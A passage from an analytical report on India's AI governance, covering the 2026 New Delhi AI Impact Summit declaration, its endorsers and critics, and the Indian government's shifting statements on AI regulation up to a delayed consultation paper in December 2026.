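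The declaration is also weak on access, Modi's favourite subject. The participants recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, but promise neither money nor computing power. The Paris signatories had called for measures against market concentration, which the New Delhi text does not mention. Yet the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan.

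Negotiators had settled the declaration's wording before the summit began, so nothing said in New Delhi about frontier risks changed it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, which differs from the final text only in small corrections of grammar, spelling and punctuation and in the blanks left for the endorsers.

Singh had said that the declaration would come out on 19 February, Gupta reported in *‘We will create an enabling environment for investments in AI’*. It appeared two days later. The wording had not changed, so the organisers probably used the extra time to collect signatures. On 20 February Vaishnaw said that 70 countries had signed and that negotiations with others were continuing, Business Today reported in *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). He pointed out that this already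 exceeded the Paris statement's total of about 60, according to The Pioneer's *AI summit draws $250 bn infra commitments*.

On 21 February Vaishnaw announced 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's later list has 92 names. The addition appears to be Colombia, which is missing from an earlier list of 89 in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade.

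China endorsed the declaration, and so did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. India also obtained the signatures of Russia and Ukraine, and of Iran and Israel. This was a diplomatic success, but the mild text made it easier. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington could sign anyway because the declaration provides only for voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

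Kratsios also had his own definition of sovereignty. He argued that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and wanted countries to build their AI on American technology. India moved closer to Washington during the summit by joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure semiconductor supply chains and counter China's AI efforts.

### The safety work

The Trusted AI Commons, a repository, was one of two products of Ravindran's working group. It is meant to help governments and developers who lack the tools to test AI systems for their own languages and conditions. India will host it, and the OECD has agreed to make its contents more visible. In June 2026, the organisers had yet to launch it. Ravindran told Nidhi Singh that they had not received enough money to develop new tests, so the repository would at first only collect other people's work (Singh and Ravindran).

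The other product was the guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. Before the summit, Transformer had described it as a planned "global governance framework for AI". Ravindran said the finished note was instead a list of issues that a national policy should address, including regulation, skills and computing power. He thought almost none of the 22 countries would have supported a prescriptive text.

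Officials discussed frontier AI most frankly at a session on international safety coordination on 20 February, organised by AI Safety Connect, a group that brings governments and companies together on the subject. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the session. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, wanted countries to coordinate their reporting of AI incidents, and said that developers might sometimes need to pause for testing. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared AI policy to aviation, where regulators set safe distances between aircraft only after long research and simulation. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that rules have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

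Sangbu Kim of the World Bank proposed that developing countries learn from exercises in which large technology companies attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted the leading laboratories to slow their race to build superintelligence, which he called the greatest danger.

Digital Watch lists no Indian minister or official among the speakers. But Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), the government's own summary, opens by describing frontier AI capabilities as "advancing faster than the institutions designed to govern them". That is blunter than anything about frontier AI in the declaration India had negotiated.

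Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, also came to New Delhi to present the second International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel he led. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose models can do and the dangers they pose. It also discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a threshold. Like the Paris statement, the AI Impact Declaration sets no such thresholds, and it does not mention the report.

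A new network of researchers and civil society groups sought to connect safety research with the countries where companies are deploying AI. Its projects include tests of models in many languages and guidelines for procurement, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued at the launch that the countries with the most to gain from AI for development were the most excluded from governing its safety. The network is independent of governments, but Ravindran said the IndiaAI Mission approved of it.

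### Criticism and replies

Some of the complaints were about organisation. Delegates went without food or water during a security lockdown before a visit by Modi, and the organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, although people had registered for that day. An entrepreneur from Bengaluru reported that his company's wearable devices had been stolen from inside the security zone, and Delhi police recovered them. The government extended the exhibition by a day, citing public enthusiasm, and Vaishnaw called the summit a grand success.

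The most embarrassing episode began when a representative of Galgotias University presented a robot dog at the exhibition as the university's own development. Social media users recognised it as a Go2, a commercial product of the Chinese company Unitree. Vaishnaw had shared a clip of the robot online but then deleted it. The opposition Congress party attacked the government over the affair. Krishnan said that the government did not want exhibitors to show things that were not theirs, and the organisers told the university to leave its stall. The university apologised and called its representative "ill-informed". None of them addressed Vaishnaw's mistake in sharing the clip.

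A more lasting complaint, from civil society groups, was that unions and human rights groups had no equivalent of the company heads' roundtable with Modi. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* called for deeper engagement and argued that the Safe and Trusted AI group had concentrated on technical tools, when safety also depends on social, legal and political conditions. Krishnan defended the summit, saying India had deliberately opened it to give more people access to leading thinkers. Ravindran added that no companies had belonged to his working group, only countries and international organisations, though that membership also excluded civil society.

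Brookings, whose researchers took part, called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Krishnan had insisted beforehand that it was a platform for global dialogue, but Singh's stated goal of presenting India as the world's AI provider supports the critics' view. Others thought the agenda was too broad. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect said a good consultant would have advised India to push one or two things instead of seven. When Transformer raised this with Singh, he said he did not know why people would say that, since the agenda was "wide and comprehensive".

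Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates had discussed loss of control, national security and child safety in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but none of it had reached the official outcome. Ravindran answered this kind of criticism in June with an estimate that more than 60% of the summit's events had dealt with safety, access, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad to show how much time went to safety, let alone to frontier risks.

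Ravindran's better argument was that in countries where AI could improve basic health care, education and public services, it would be wrong to open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". He gave no source for that number, and many AI researchers would put the risk far higher. His argument is a good reason to begin with the benefits, but it does not explain why the declaration left out risk altogether. In the same interview, he acknowledged that frontier risks had changed in ways that would have seemed speculative a year earlier, and that the frameworks for managing them would have to keep pace.

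## Statements on regulation and safety, March 2024 to December 2026

The Indian government's first attempt to control the release of AI models came four months after the Bletchley Park summit and lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to users in India. Platforms also had to label such models to warn users that the output might be wrong, and to make sure that their AI did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections, with a general election weeks away. In late February Chandrasekhar, who was still minister of state, had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot gave a critical answer to a question about Modi.

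Start-up founders and investors objected at once, fearing that waiting for permission would hurt small companies more than large ones. Lawyers doubted that the Information Technology Act let the ministry require permission. The advisory also did not define "under-tested" or describe a test that a model could pass. Chandrasekhar replied that it applied to large platforms and not to start-ups, but the text contained no such exemption. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission.

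As written, the first version was stricter than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and it was consistent with Chandrasekhar's warning that innovation had outrun regulation. But it dealt mainly with unreliable or biased output rather than frontier risks. It also gave officials no test to apply, so they could only have decided case by case. The episode fits Mohanty and Sahu's description of a government that swung between hands-off and interventionist approaches.

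### The AI safety institute

On 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, Vaishnaw announced that India would set up an AI safety institute. He describes it as a "virtual network" of institutions, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. Britain's institute, by contrast, employs its own researchers and tests some models before their release. India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission. As Nadkarni (2026) explains in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, its task is to advance Indian research on AI safety and to develop tools, evaluation methods, standards and risk-assessment frameworks suited to India.

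Many of India's AI researchers already work at its technical universities, so the design meant the government could begin without recruiting a large staff or competing with company salaries. Researchers spread across the country are also well placed to test models in Indian languages. But a network has no single team that could examine a new frontier model at short notice, and a developer may hesitate to share an unreleased model with several campuses. The arrangement therefore suits research on bias or deepfakes better than tests of whether a model can hack a bank or evade human control.

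Nadkarni reports that in late July 2026 the government told parliament the Mission was supporting 13 responsible AI projects, in areas such as bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. MeitY had selected eight projects in October 2024, before it announced the institute, so the total is a poor measure of what the institute has added.

The international network of safety institutes that the leaders in Seoul had proposed held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. India was not among the founding members, which included Kenya. The network was therefore open to developing countries, and the simplest explanation for India's absence is that it had no institute yet.

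### The AI Governance Guidelines

In July 2025 MeitY formed a committee to draft a framework for AI governance and asked it to draw on existing laws, according to the Press Information Bureau. The ministry released the resulting AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November. They contain seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and recommendations in six areas. The Guidelines state that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage".

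The guidelines instead rely on India's existing statutes, with amendments to fill any gaps identified. Companies would adopt further safeguards voluntarily, and their liability would depend on their role and the level of risk. The guidelines also propose a database of AI incidents, with no penalty for those who report them. As in aviation, the reasoning is that people are more willing to report a failure if the report will not be used against them.

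Nasscom, the trade body of India's IT industry, called the sentence about not needing a law "a near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control*. It also praised the guidelines for drawing on actual incidents rather than regulating hypothetical harms.

Learning from incidents is the weakest part of the approach. It works for frequent, limited harms such as biased loan decisions, because regulators can study the early cases and protect later customers, but it works badly for catastrophes, which governments have to prevent the first time. The guidelines define safety more broadly than most ministerial speeches, listing loss of control and threats to national security among AI's risks, but voluntary measures offer little protection against either.

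Krishnan explained the same week that the priority was innovation, so "regulation is not the priority today", Aryan (2025) reported for Business Standard. He added that the government would "not be found wanting" if legislation became necessary. In December, at a meeting of the business association Assocham, he said India already had many laws and that the government was being careful not to hinder the industry. He expected AI to raise productivity, which he considered essential for India to become a developed nation by 2047, according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. He said AI would eliminate some jobs and create others, and that India's workforce was better placed for the change than those of many other countries.

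These are reasons not to regulate badly or too soon. The government also claimed that existing law was adequate, which they do not show. On 19 December it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the Information Technology Act, data protection law and sector regulators could deal with many of AI's risks. This argument is reasonable for the risks it named, which were bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and a lack of transparency, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

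### Vaishnaw's techno-legal approach

Krishnan argued mainly about timing, while Vaishnaw argued against using law as the first tool. In a speech before the New Delhi summit, Vaishnaw said many parts of the world treated AI safety as a legal challenge and believed a law would ensure it, Zee Business reported. He said India had taken "a very different approach" and gave the safety institute's network as an example. Whenever regulation and innovation conflict, he said, "we consciously tilt towards innovation" (Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*).

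Vaishnaw made the argument again at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, on a panel called "AI Power Play, No Referees" (Digital India, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, 2026). This time he gave law a larger role. He said India's strategy combines robust legislation with home-grown technical tools to produce safeguards that a court will accept as evidence (Patel, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*, 2026).

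Deepfakes show why he has a point. A ban on deceptive videos is hard to enforce if nobody can prove that a particular video is fake, so a detector whose findings stand up in court makes the ban more useful. But a techno-legal approach still needs laws that specify which companies must use the detector, how reliable it must be and what happens to a company that ignores its results. Detection also comes after a model has produced something, which is too late for some of the dangers that the Seoul ministers described.

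At the New Delhi summit Vaishnaw extended the approach to copyright. Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026) reported that the government was looking for techno-legal ways to pay creators fairly for the books, films and journalism that AI models learn from, without stopping innovation. Though usually cautious about new laws, he said on 20 February that India had to "create a new legal framework for cybersecurity" because of the threats it now faced, Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026) reported. The AI Impact Declaration, announced the next day, mentions no risks.

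Also on 20 February, India's first binding obligations written specifically for AI took effect, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. These amendments to the rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act define synthetic content as audio or video that AI has created or altered and that appears real. Platforms such as X and Instagram must remove such content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work are exempt, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government later proposed that a label stay visible throughout a synthetic video.

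At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar had asked for platforms to be accountable, and these rules provide some of that accountability. But they apply only to platforms and do not require developers to test a model before releasing it.

Before the February summit, Singh talked about the safety of frontier models more directly than his minister, Vaishnaw, but his main interest was wider access to AI resources. Vaishnaw talked more about deepfakes and tools for detecting them. Neither was pressing for an AI law.

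In April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates AI policy among ministries and industry regulators. A committee of technology and policy experts supports the group, according to Nadkarni. The guidelines had recommended a coordinating body as part of a system that would work without a new law.

### June and July 2026: the first calls for a law

By June, Vaishnaw had changed his mind about the need for a statute. "I do think there is a requirement for a new law", he told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, in an interview that exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) reported on 10 June. He said the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, when parliament passed the Information Technology Act. The ministry was already discussing the matter with industry, and he still wanted innovation to continue while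 citizens stayed safe. *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026) pointed out that this reversed both MeitY's position and his own 2023 reply to parliament.

The Act's age does not explain the timing, since the Act was almost as old in December, when the government told parliament that it was sufficient. Something more recent must have mattered, and cybersecurity is a good candidate. In early June the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks until the end of the month to report gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. Deputy governor Swaminathan Janakiraman confirmed on 5 June that the central bank and a forum of several regulators were occupied with models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Nadkarni. On 24 June the bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI models that lenders buy from outside suppliers.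 Indian regulators were therefore responding to particular frontier models before the government had any bill.

Krishnan confirmed the new direction at a cybersecurity event on 3 July. He said existing law had been adequate for the government's first concerns, including deepfakes, but "we may need to make a new law" as threats evolved (Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He denied any inconsistency, saying that he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and "it appears that the time is getting right". His own remarks in November support this, since he had not ruled out regulation then. The Pioneer reported that he would not predict when a law might arrive, because the ministry could prepare a draft but did not control what happened to it after that. On 9 July he said that consultations and drafting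 would begin.

Soon afterwards, Manish Tewari, an opposition member, asked in parliament whether generative AI systems and chatbots counted as "intermediaries" under the Information Technology Act. The Act generally protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content that they carry, provided they follow the rules. According to Nadkarni, Prasada replied that the answer depended on the nature of the service, the functions of the AI system and the relevant provisions. The question is difficult because a chatbot composes its answers, which makes it look more like an author than a carrier. But Prasada's reply leaves companies unable to tell in advance whether they are protected, a gap that a law could fill.

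According to a summary by Vision IAS, *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), the Indian Express reported in late July that the ministry's plans under consideration included a consent-based framework for synthetic content, limits on the autonomy of AI agents, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test high-risk applications under a regulator's supervision. SuperKalam's summary, *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes*, says that two legal experts were drafting separate liability frameworks, and attributes the government's rethink to deepfakes and concerns about agents.

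Under a consent rule, the victim of a deepfake could object because nobody had asked permission to use their face or voice, and would no longer have to prove deception or damage. Legal limits on what an AI agent may do unsupervised are more important for safety. They would partly put into law Modi's call in February for people to keep command of AI, but the ministry has not published any.

### Arguments over the law

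In May, before Vaishnaw's interview, the technology lawyer Pavan Duggal called for a dedicated AI law and another for cybersecurity. He said trade bodies wanted minimal regulation and were open to regulating themselves, but that it would be wrong to leave AI entirely to the market, according to NewKerala (2026). He preferred a short set of very clear rules because he thought over-regulation would be "overkill".

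In August, Jain and Tiwari (2026) argued in *India's AI Reckoning* that India should abandon its light-touch approach to AI regulation and pass comprehensive legislation that protects workers and makes the country less vulnerable to events abroad. They cited recent US restrictions on advanced AI models as one reason. Their focus on workers contrasts with Krishnan's confidence about jobs.

In an academic discussion published by Bose (2026), one speaker thought the need for a single AI law was still debatable because so much about AI remains undiscovered, and preferred that experts in each sector write rules for their own field. The central bank acted within weeks, which supports this view. But sector rules cover users of AI better than its developers. A bank regulator can tell a bank how to defend itself against a model's hacking abilities, but has no obvious power over the company that trained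 the model.

Nasscom's earlier stance was close to the sceptics'. It wanted the government to identify real gaps and amend existing statutes before considering any law covering all sectors. A government that now wants such a law would need to show which gaps it has found, and a consultation paper would be the natural place to do that.

### The consultation paper

At the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI on 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said he would ask his department for a "regulation-focused consultation paper, which focuses on safety", and called safety "the most important point", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He promised the paper within a month and said it would form the basis for future regulations.

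He also explained what he meant by safety, starting with deepfakes. He said they were improving quickly and that people who believed them were "lured into doing wrong things". The paper, he said, would also cover cybersecurity, user harm, psychological disorders, training for workers and ways to make sure that no part of society was left behind. Cybersecurity ranges from petty fraud to attacks on power grids, but the other topics concern harms to individual users or effects on society. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, the frontier risks that India had acknowledged in the texts it signed at Bletchley and Seoul.

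In the speech he kept much of his older position. He said AI "cannot be regulated by law alone" and needed a techno-legal solution, and that the industry had to take "the primary responsibility". Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) quotes him as saying that industry would have to undertake the bulk of the regulations. That could mean that companies must obey detailed duties or that they will write their own, which would lead to very different laws. He also announced that only companies on an approved list could bid for government AI projects. This would let the government set conditions for its suppliers without waiting for parliament.

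A day earlier, Business Standard had reported in a headline that Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, believed India must be part of talks on regulating AI safety. In February the government had presented its summit as a move away from the emphasis on safety.

On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, Vaishnaw said AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that now called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). In June he had mainly called the old Act outdated, but now he said the danger itself had grown. EconoTimes reported that he did not say which risks had crossed the threshold or what had prompted the change. He named banking, insurance, finance, manufacturing and services as sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no obligations for them. The consultation paper was now due in the "coming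 weeks", with no date given.

In the same speech, Vaishnaw proposed that the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He also wanted human oversight to extend across AI systems and their uses. Shared evaluation is closer to the agenda of the Seoul ministers than anything in the AI Impact Declaration is. The choice of countries is surprising because Indian ministers had spent three years arguing that a few powers should not set the rules for everyone. Vaishnaw probably counted India among the top few. According to Patel, he had rejected the International Monetary Fund's description of India as a "second-tier" AI economy in Davos, citing a Stanford University ranking.

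No paper had appeared when the month ended in early November. On 9 November Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors, such as defence and aerospace, to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems. The concern is dependence on other countries. A foreign government cannot cut off an Indian model, and sensitive data may be easier to keep in India. But Indian models are not necessarily safer in other respects, and the institute's network would still have to test them for errors and security flaws.

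MeitY had still not published its consultation paper on 6 December and cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concerns about AI and encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages. If the ministry is rewriting the paper to cover what the newest models can do, the delay could produce a better law than one designed around deepfakes. But advanced models will keep developing, and if the ministry waits for them to settle before it consults anyone, it will not have a law for a long time.
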